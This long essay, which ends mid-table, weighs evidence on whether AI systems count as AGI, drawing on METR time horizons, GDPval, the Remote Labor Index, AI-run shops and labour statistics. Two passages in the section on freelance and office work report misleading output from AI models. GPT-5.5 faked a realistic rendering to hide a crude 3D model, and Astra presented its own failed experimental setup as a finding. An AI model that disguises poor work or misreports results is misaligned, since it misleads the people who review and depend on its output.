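| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026 METR published results on a new set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, so the title of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, exaggerates.

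The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time don't fit neatly with the earlier figures. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, but 27 hours is only five times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon a year earlier. The most likely reason is that the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length. When METR changed the tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon had already risen from two hours 17 minutes to three hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same.

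Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, she thought her guess was much too low. Her January guess was close to METR's November figure, but the change of tasks makes it hard to say whether that guess or her later view was right.

Estimates of long horizons are uncertain mainly because few people have done the long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when models succeed at nearly every task. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

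ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR also excludes failed human attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and recent models would look less capable, which could bias even the doubling time.

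A doubled time horizon does not mean doubled ability, although Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the trend as AI getting "twice as good". Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in the chart was easier to achieve than it looks, and the later growth is more impressive.

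### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The headline figures use a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept. At 80%, the 2025 systems had much shorter horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, gives METR's original figures as 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4.

Press coverage has mentioned an even bigger drop, from 12 hours at a 50% success rate to 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are probably METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, since that model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours.

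Some drop is unavoidable, because errors add up over a long task. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

chance of success = ½^(t ÷ h)

Setting the probability of success to 0.8 gives t ÷ h = log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

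| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate | Reported 80% horizon | Reported 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (probably) | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes | 0.10 |

All three models do worse at 80% than a constant failure rate would suggest. One explanation is that agents fail some tasks, even short ones, because they lack a necessary ability, as well as because mistakes build up over time. An agent that could never do 10% of tasks, whatever their length, and had a constant failure rate on the rest would have a ratio of 0.20, about the same as o3's and GPT-5's. If it could never do 16% of tasks, the ratio would be 0.09, close to Opus 4.6's.

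Other patterns would also fit, but this one agrees with METR's finding that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. A short 80% horizon may therefore reflect uneven ability as much as carelessness. The ratio for Opus 4.6 also depends on a very uncertain estimate of its 50% horizon. If the true value were 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, the 80% horizon of 70 minutes would be 0.22 of it.

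If the 80% horizon of late-2026 systems is between 0.10 and 0.32 times their 50% horizon, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about three to nine hours. METR does not publish horizons for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. If the failure rate were constant, the 99% horizon would be 1.4% of the 50% horizon, or about 23 minutes for a 27-hour model.

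### Work without an answer key

METR's scoring programs can test whether software works, but not whether a research question was worth asking. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Software can pass every test and still be so badly organised that it is hard to maintain.

In November, METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

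The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar". But there are few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Most adults would fail to design an evaluation that METR would use, because the work is specialized. This result is therefore good evidence that models cannot yet replace METR's researchers, but weak evidence that they fall short of an ordinary educated person. The philosophy result is more relevant because people did better on the same task. However, philosophy questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so the test may partly measure whether a model agrees with the people who set the standard.

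Epoch AI found a similar split in the speed of progress. AI had recently begun improving faster mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### What happens to real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a post from November, covers work that the company's researchers gave to coding agents as part of their jobs, whereas METR chose its tasks to test agents. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

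The growth rates are much closer. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, where b was about 0.8, a rise in success from 23% to 46% means the horizon became three to four times as long. Over seven or eight months, that is a doubling about every four months. This is a rough calculation from two numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But it suggests that the horizon on real research work can be far shorter than on METR's tasks while growing at a similar pace.

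Success also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Inference code is fairly easy to test, because you can check whether it gives the right output quickly, so the lack of an answer key can't explain every weakness. Large internal programs that the agent has never seen may be just as big an obstacle.

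An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier reviewed the agents' sessions to judge whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

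In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an agent that fails at more than half of its two-hour tasks could meet it, even though few people would call an intern with that record good.

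### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that they do, by a very large factor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. Naam thinks that benchmark designers end up choosing clear-cut tasks, even within computer science, because they need tasks that a machine can mark, and that this leaves out the messiness of real work.

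Naam estimates that the real horizon, meaning the length of task a system finishes 80% of the time, is about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI, according to Faisal. His estimates from METR's chart for the same models are about six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. For the best models available on September 1, he gets 26.7 hours, 177 times Google's nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest.

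Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a horizon. METR did not measure it. METR's own figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, and its 80% figure must be lower. Naam's largest ratios are therefore better evidence against this kind of extrapolation than against METR. The remaining gap is still large, as the comparison at 50% also suggests.

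Some of the gap may come from whose working time is used for comparison, rather than from ability. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code. If an insider could do a job in 30 minutes that would take a newcomer three hours, the same agent would look six times worse when measured against insiders.

The choice of tasks also matters. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day. Someone running several agents at once can give one of them a task that will probably fail and that nobody would assign to a colleague. Researchers may also give vague instructions, change their minds halfway or ask for something impossible. An experienced colleague might have pointed out the problem, but a failure of this kind is weak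 evidence of how long a task the agent can finish.

Even a modest number of these failures would sharply lower the 80% horizon. If 20% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, no agent, however capable, can reach 80% at any task length, so the horizon is zero. With slightly fewer such failures, the horizon could easily be nine minutes. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to them, which may be why the gap there is closer to tenfold than to Naam's ratios of 33 or more.

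Other choices could instead make agents look better than they are. Researchers have reasons to delegate the tasks they expect an agent to do well and keep the rest. OpenAI also excludes uncertain outcomes, which are probably common in work that is hard to judge. To find out how much of the gap comes from ability, OpenAI could give experienced employees and agents the same random sample of these requests, with the same information, and have people mark the results without knowing who produced them.

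Naam is right that a METR horizon should not be used to predict how long an agent can work unsupervised in an office, and METR gives the same warning in its explanation of the method. His evidence is weaker on how much of the difference comes from the agents.

Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and the results give some support to Naam's doubts about benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the starting point for Naam's estimates.

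### Long software tasks and generality

A task that takes a skilled person three days usually requires planning, tracking progress and recovering from mistakes. People use these abilities in almost every job, so a 27-hour horizon is some evidence of general ability even if nearly all the tasks involve software. It also counts against part of Benjamin Todd's case that AGI has not been achieved, which included the claim that models could not manage projects of more than a couple of days.

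But the same model can have very different horizons in different fields. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. GPT-6 Astra is much better with a screen, so the gap in computer use has probably shrunk, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

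A model's shortest horizon across the important kinds of intellectual work is therefore better evidence of whether it is general than its longest. If a model could do three days of programming but only ten minutes of negotiation, calling it a three-day worker would be as misleading as averaging GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory. Nobody has measured horizons in enough kinds of work to identify the shortest, and measuring them would be especially hard for work that depends on judgement, because testers can't mark it automatically.

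Even a very long time horizon on METR's tasks would reveal little about long-term memory, because each task includes everything a newcomer needs. A hundred-hour task of this kind still would not test whether an agent can learn how a particular company works.

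## Paid work: trial projects, AI-run businesses and employment figures

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most paid work and does so largely on its own. According to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the start of AGI in this sense.

Researchers can test AI's ability to do paid work by giving it real jobs, or by looking at whether employers have stopped hiring people. In 2005, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which the AGI Society lists among proposed tests for AGI. It measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The machines would not need to have taken those jobs, since an employer may have other reasons to keep a person. Economic substitution goes further, requiring that AI is doing paid work that employers would otherwise have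 hired people to do.

Doing "most" economically valuable work is a high bar for a system without a body. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, and that the tasks they can perform make up 34% of working hours. Physical tasks therefore take up about 45% of working hours in total. An AI system that worked only on a computer would have to do about nine-tenths of the remaining work to reach half of all working hours.

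### Single deliverables and whole projects

Two papers from October 2025 tested AI on paid work and got very different results. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. Each task is a request for a finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck, and usually includes reference files. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI's version with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

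The researchers work at OpenAI, but the best model was a competitor's, Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. That is slightly below parity, which would be above 50% because ties count in the AI's favour. For example, if an AI and a professional were equally good and tied in a tenth of comparisons, the AI would win or tie 55% of the time.

Graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI because, for example, OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so the result depends partly on taste.

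*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole projects that people had already completed, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project had a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Three evaluators decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it met the brief as well as the professional's work.

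| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | One deliverable | Everything a client ordered |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Range of work | 44 mainly digital occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
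| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Manus, an agent made by the company Butterfly Effect, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in some sets of 3D images a house looked different from one view to the next.

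Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the scoring was reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the low scores is that typical failures, such as a corrupt file or a video that stops after eight seconds, are easy to recognise.

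### How both results can be true

The two pass marks are more alike than they look, since both compare the AI's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat stricter. On GDPval, if the professional's report is worse, an expert may prefer an AI's report that a client would send back. But this difference in strictness can't explain most of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents did no worse on longer freelance projects than on shorter ones, so length is probably not the explanation, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they produced some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

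The kind of work matters more. GDPval includes some video, audio and design files, but much of it is writing, analysis and office documents. The Remote Labor Index has far more architecture, animation, product design and game development. To check this work, an agent has to open it in the right program and look or listen carefully, which the 2025 systems did badly. They were much better at editing audio, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts, most of which need little visual checking.

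How much people pay for a job is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that Anthropic's Fable wrote a highly specialised program for a graphics chip, and that it ran 18.71 times as fast as a well-optimised standard version. Few programmers could write it, but the agents failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project cost only $200.

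Both studies give the AI all the information it needs at the start and leave out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. At work, finding out what the customer wants may take longer than writing the report, so even a perfect GDPval score would not show that AI could replace the professionals who wrote the tasks.

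### Scores since 2025

Scores on both tests have risen quickly. DevStyler and *LLM Benchmark Watch* report the GDPval scores for OpenAI's models, and Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the scores for freelance projects.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 3.75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |
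| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5 matches or beats a professional in about 85% of comparisons on one test, but would satisfy only about 6% of clients on another. Quoting only one of these figures gives a very misleading impression of how much paid work AI can do.

The improved results on freelance projects come partly from better software and larger budgets. In 2025 agents could spend up to $30 per project. For the newest three models, the testers raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. These changes make the comparison with 2025 less exact but give a better measure of what AI can do now.

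Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, far ahead of every other model on the list.

If a client tried Fable 5 first on every project and it always spent its full $150 limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate. The average project cost $633 when a professional did it. If Fable 5 spent half its limit, each acceptable result would cost about $475. The client would also have to check every result and pay a professional for the projects that failed.

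Checking AI work can't easily be left to another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as human reviewers did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom. A judge would have to open the project's 3D file to see that the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

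The leaderboard has no scores for Astra or the other late-2026 systems. OpenAI also left GDPval out of Astra's launch, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out. The omission is strange because OpenAI invoked an economic definition of AGI at the launch, though it doesn't mean that Astra did badly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 67.5% for Fable 5. This suggests that the newer models may do better on design projects.

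### Office software and everyday assignments

Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers office workflows. 吴 (2026) concludes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?") that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still fails often when a process is long and the goal is vague.

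That is plausible, but the three scores do not prove it, because the tests have different tasks and scoring rules. OpenAI used only the OSWorld tasks that work offline, and counted partial credit. An agent that completes seven of the ten steps in updating a customer's records may get most of the marks even though the records are still wrong. The share of tasks that Astra fully completed could be much lower than 72.6%.

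A score well below 100% can also match a person's. DevStyler reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on an earlier version, OSWorld-Verified, where people scored 72.4%. OpenAI's table has no human scores for the three newer tests, so it doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people on them.

It does show rapid improvement on AutomationBench, where OpenAI's previous model scored 18.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Scores on Agents' Last Exam rose more slowly, from 53.6% to 59.3%.

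In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee.

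Hong and colleagues would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, for example, Astra gave the models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who trusted the write-up would have drawn the wrong conclusion, and would have had to go through the experiment again to find the mistake.

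The result is less negative than it appears because Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the test will always consist of tasks that AI can't fully do. To measure how much staff work AI has replaced, they would need to keep the easy tasks and report how much staff time those tasks used to take.

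The newsletter Latent.Space is much more positive. Its writers had early access to Astra, used it for a wide range of practical work, and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer that anyone could hire for less than $6 an hour. They found that it could choose and train models, fix whole systems and direct other agents. Their experience is good evidence that Astra can do a large part of an engineer's work. But they chose the tasks and supervised the results themselves, and they didn't compare Astra with a human engineer doing the same work.

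### Shops run by AI

Running a business tests abilities that a single project doesn't. The agent has to remember suppliers, set prices, deal with people who ask for things for free and handle the consequences of its earlier decisions. Profit is also harder to fake than a benchmark score, at least over a long period.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. People restocked the shelves, while the model chose products, set prices and answered customers. It found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts when customers persuaded it to.

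In a later case, an AI managed an actual shop in San Francisco. Huxiu reports that the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months under AI management. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved time off for staff without enough thought.

The loss alone is weak evidence, because many new shops lose money at first and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager. The reasons for the loss are more informative, because they include failures at ordinary management tasks, such as paying the rent on time and checking that someone will be there to open the shop. An educated adult with no retail experience would probably see that these tasks mattered. Project Vend had similar failures, in which the model understood individual requests but did not protect the business as a whole.

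A profit would be similarly hard to interpret, because an AI-run shop might succeed thanks to a good location or customers who were curious about it. A convincing test would put AI in charge of many similar businesses, compare them with human-managed ones for at least a year, and count every hour of human help.

### Employment and productivity figures

National statistics cover far more work than any trial, but they rarely show why an employer didn't hire someone. Economists therefore compare jobs by their exposure to AI, meaning the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI is replacing people, employment should fall more in exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, than in less exposed jobs such as plumbing.

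The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. However, the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". The 19% is a gap between young workers and other workers, not the share of young workers who lost a job to AI, and part of it may reflect employment growth elsewhere.

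The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. This would fit firms keeping their existing employees but taking on fewer beginners. Companies can do that quietly and without redundancy payments, so the effects of AI may appear in hiring well before they appear in unemployment.

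Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the fall in Canada. It could also explain part of the fall in France and the United States if industries exposed to AI happened to suffer more from it.

Surveys of firms add to the uncertainty. Huxiu describes a European Central Bank survey in which companies that made heavy use of AI were more likely than others to add staff. The survey doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company can more easily afford both new software and employees. It might also grow by taking customers from competitors, who then cut staff. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), which uses data from November 2025, reports job cuts in office support, translation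 and customer service, partly offset by new jobs managing AI.

Freelancing should show AI's effects early, because a client can replace a freelancer without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from the message that AI creates work for people. The larger budgets of AI-related projects are also weak evidence about freelancers whose clients have replaced them with a chatbot.

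US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI had replaced a tenth of the country's paid hours in a year while total output stayed the same, output per remaining hour would have risen by 11%. Even if AI caused all of the actual increase, by the same calculation it would have replaced only about 2% of hours.

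The figure could miss some effects. People who lose good jobs may move to less productive ones, which would hold down the average. The figure also leaves out most of the benefit when someone uses a free chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a medical letter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. That is well under 1% of the US economy, so the missing benefit is too small to hide the replacement of most human work.

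### Does slow adoption hide what AI can do?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful general technologies take decades to change an economy. A new method first has to become a useful product. Companies then have to trust it, reorganise around it and satisfy regulators. When factories first got electricity, for example, many owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

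On this view, ordinary productivity figures in 2026 are compatible with very capable AI. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same point to explain why they tested ability directly instead of waiting for economic data. Anthropic's study of robots gives an extreme example of the gap between what machines can do and where they replace people. Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI software should spread much faster because it is easy to copy.

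According to 吴, Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to identify the turning point afterwards.

The comparison with electricity has a weakness. Factory owners had to rebuild because motors couldn't adapt to their buildings, whereas new employees learn the company's software, ask colleagues how things work and fit into processes designed for people. An AI that could do the same would need much less reorganisation than electricity did. The more general and autonomous a system is, the less convincing the workplace becomes as an explanation for slow adoption. If companies have to redesign their work before AI can do it, the AI probably lacks some of people's ability to adapt.

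Some delays have causes other than the AI's ability. Hospitals and banks may need years of legal approval for a system that is already good enough, and some customers will prefer a person whatever the AI can do. The best evidence therefore comes from organisations with few such obstacles. Epoch AI understands the models, wants to automate its own work and needs nobody's permission. It still rejected the results on all the remaining tasks, but started to automate its charts once Fable 5.1 could produce them. Ability was therefore the main obstacle, at least in this case.

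Slow adoption could explain disappointing economic statistics, but not Fable 5's failures on freelance projects, because the testers had already given it the work, the software and the time.

### Can jobs disappear without general ability?

Machines have often replaced workers without having anything like general intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. Likewise, a translation program can take work from translators without being able to plan a meeting. The cuts that S&P Global reports in translation and customer service are therefore weak evidence of AGI, even if AI caused all of them.

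AI can reduce employment without doing anyone's whole job. A company might have ten analysts who each spend half their time preparing charts and half talking to clients. If AI takes over the charts and the amount of work stays the same, the company needs only five analysts, even though the AI can't do everything any one of them does. If cheaper analysis attracts twice as many clients, the company may keep all ten. Employment therefore depends on demand as well as on what AI can do.

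This may help to explain why young workers are the most affected. Companies often give beginners clearly defined tasks, such as checking figures or writing a first draft, because these are easy to explain and check. AI does well on the same tasks for similar reasons. Junior hiring can therefore fall long before AI can do a senior employee's work. Managers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, in which case the jobs disappear before AI can do them.

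People replaced by machines such as the calculator have usually recovered by moving to work that those machines couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because a system with general cognitive skills could learn the new jobs too. Whether AI can learn those jobs is a better test of its generality than the number of jobs lost.

### What economic substitution would look like

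The most direct sign of artificial general intelligence would be companies letting AI complete whole jobs and send the results to customers without a person checking each one. They would also accept responsibility for its mistakes, and would do both in many occupations, including ones where errors are hard to spot. As long as a client has to inspect every floor plan and reject five out of six, AI is at most helping with the work.

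If AI had automated most work, hiring would fall in the jobs most exposed to it while companies in those fields completed as much work as before, or more. An advertising agency that produces twice as many advertisements with half the designers may well have replaced designers with AI, but one that hires fewer designers because it has fewer customers has not. The fall in hiring would also have to reach experienced workers, because a fall confined to 22- to 25-year-olds fits the automation of beginners' tasks much better than the automation of most work.

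Wages would also fall if AI could do everything an engineer does for $6 an hour, because few companies would keep paying an engineer much more than that for the same work. The median US software developer earned more than $60 an hour in 2024. Contracts and habit can keep pay high for a while, and engineers may become more valuable if AI does the routine parts of their job. But if engineers still cost far more than AI after several years, that would suggest employers need something from them that AI can't provide.

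General substitution would also leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. If translators retrained as project managers, for example, AI would already be managing projects or would learn to about as quickly as they did. Economists could test for this by tracking people after they leave jobs exposed to AI, and by checking whether new occupations employ people for shorter and shorter periods before AI takes over the work.

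These changes would have to cover most paid work to meet the standard in OpenAI's charter, but they would not all have to happen at once. Software is the obvious place to look first because the models are unusually good at it, programs can test much of the work automatically, and technology companies adopt new tools quickly. If software companies still need large numbers of experienced engineers after several years with models like Astra, it will be hard to argue that those models could already replace people in most other jobs.

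## Criteria fixed in advance and the judgement of experts

Employment figures may take years to show whether AI has replaced most human work. To get an answer sooner, some people have specified in advance what a system would have to do to count as AGI, and others have asked experts.

A criterion is worth more if its author wrote it before seeing the result. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people but often failed at office workflows. Someone who chooses a definition of AGI after seeing both results can conclude either that it has been achieved or that it hasn't, perhaps without meaning to. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial measures twenty outcomes, because at least one will probably improve by chance, so they register the main outcome before the trial starts.

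A criterion fixed in advance can still be a poor one. In August 2025 Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and predicted that the first of four stages would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Thirteen months later it announced that Astra had reached the first stage. Forrester had published the criterion too early to have fitted it to Astra, but the first stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is a strange standard for general intelligence.

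### Have sceptics moved the goalposts?

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a cycle in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. A company releases an AI that does amazing things. Someone, usually Gary Marcus, then shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A later model does them, and the critics find new failures. Alexander was replying to a reader who thought fixing one such failure was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as creating general intelligence, and the two agreed to bet on it.

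Sceptics reply that a passed test often turns out to have measured less than people thought. Many people once expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 but could only play chess. Asking for a different test after that corrected a mistake about what chess requires.

This reply is fair as long as the standard stays the same. If a learner driver passes the written exam and then crashes, adding a road test is reasonable, because the examiner is still looking for a competent driver. Requiring a racing driver's lap times would be a new standard. A sceptic who calls the test faulty after every success also has a problem, because no result could change their mind.

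Forrester accuses Marcus of changing the standard. It says he helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, then shifted to a list of ten tasks, several of them closer to superintelligence. But Marcus agreed to the ten tasks in December 2024, about ten months before the definition appeared. Still, he now has two published standards and can cite whichever one a new model fails.

### Ten tasks and a bet

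The list comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage would otherwise give $20,000. Both said that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Each task should take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide, but it has not ruled on any of the tasks, so the last column below gives the most relevant evidence so far.

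| Task | Level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, explain its characters and plot twists, and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | Plausible, but no known trial under the bet's conditions |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Plausible, but no known trial |
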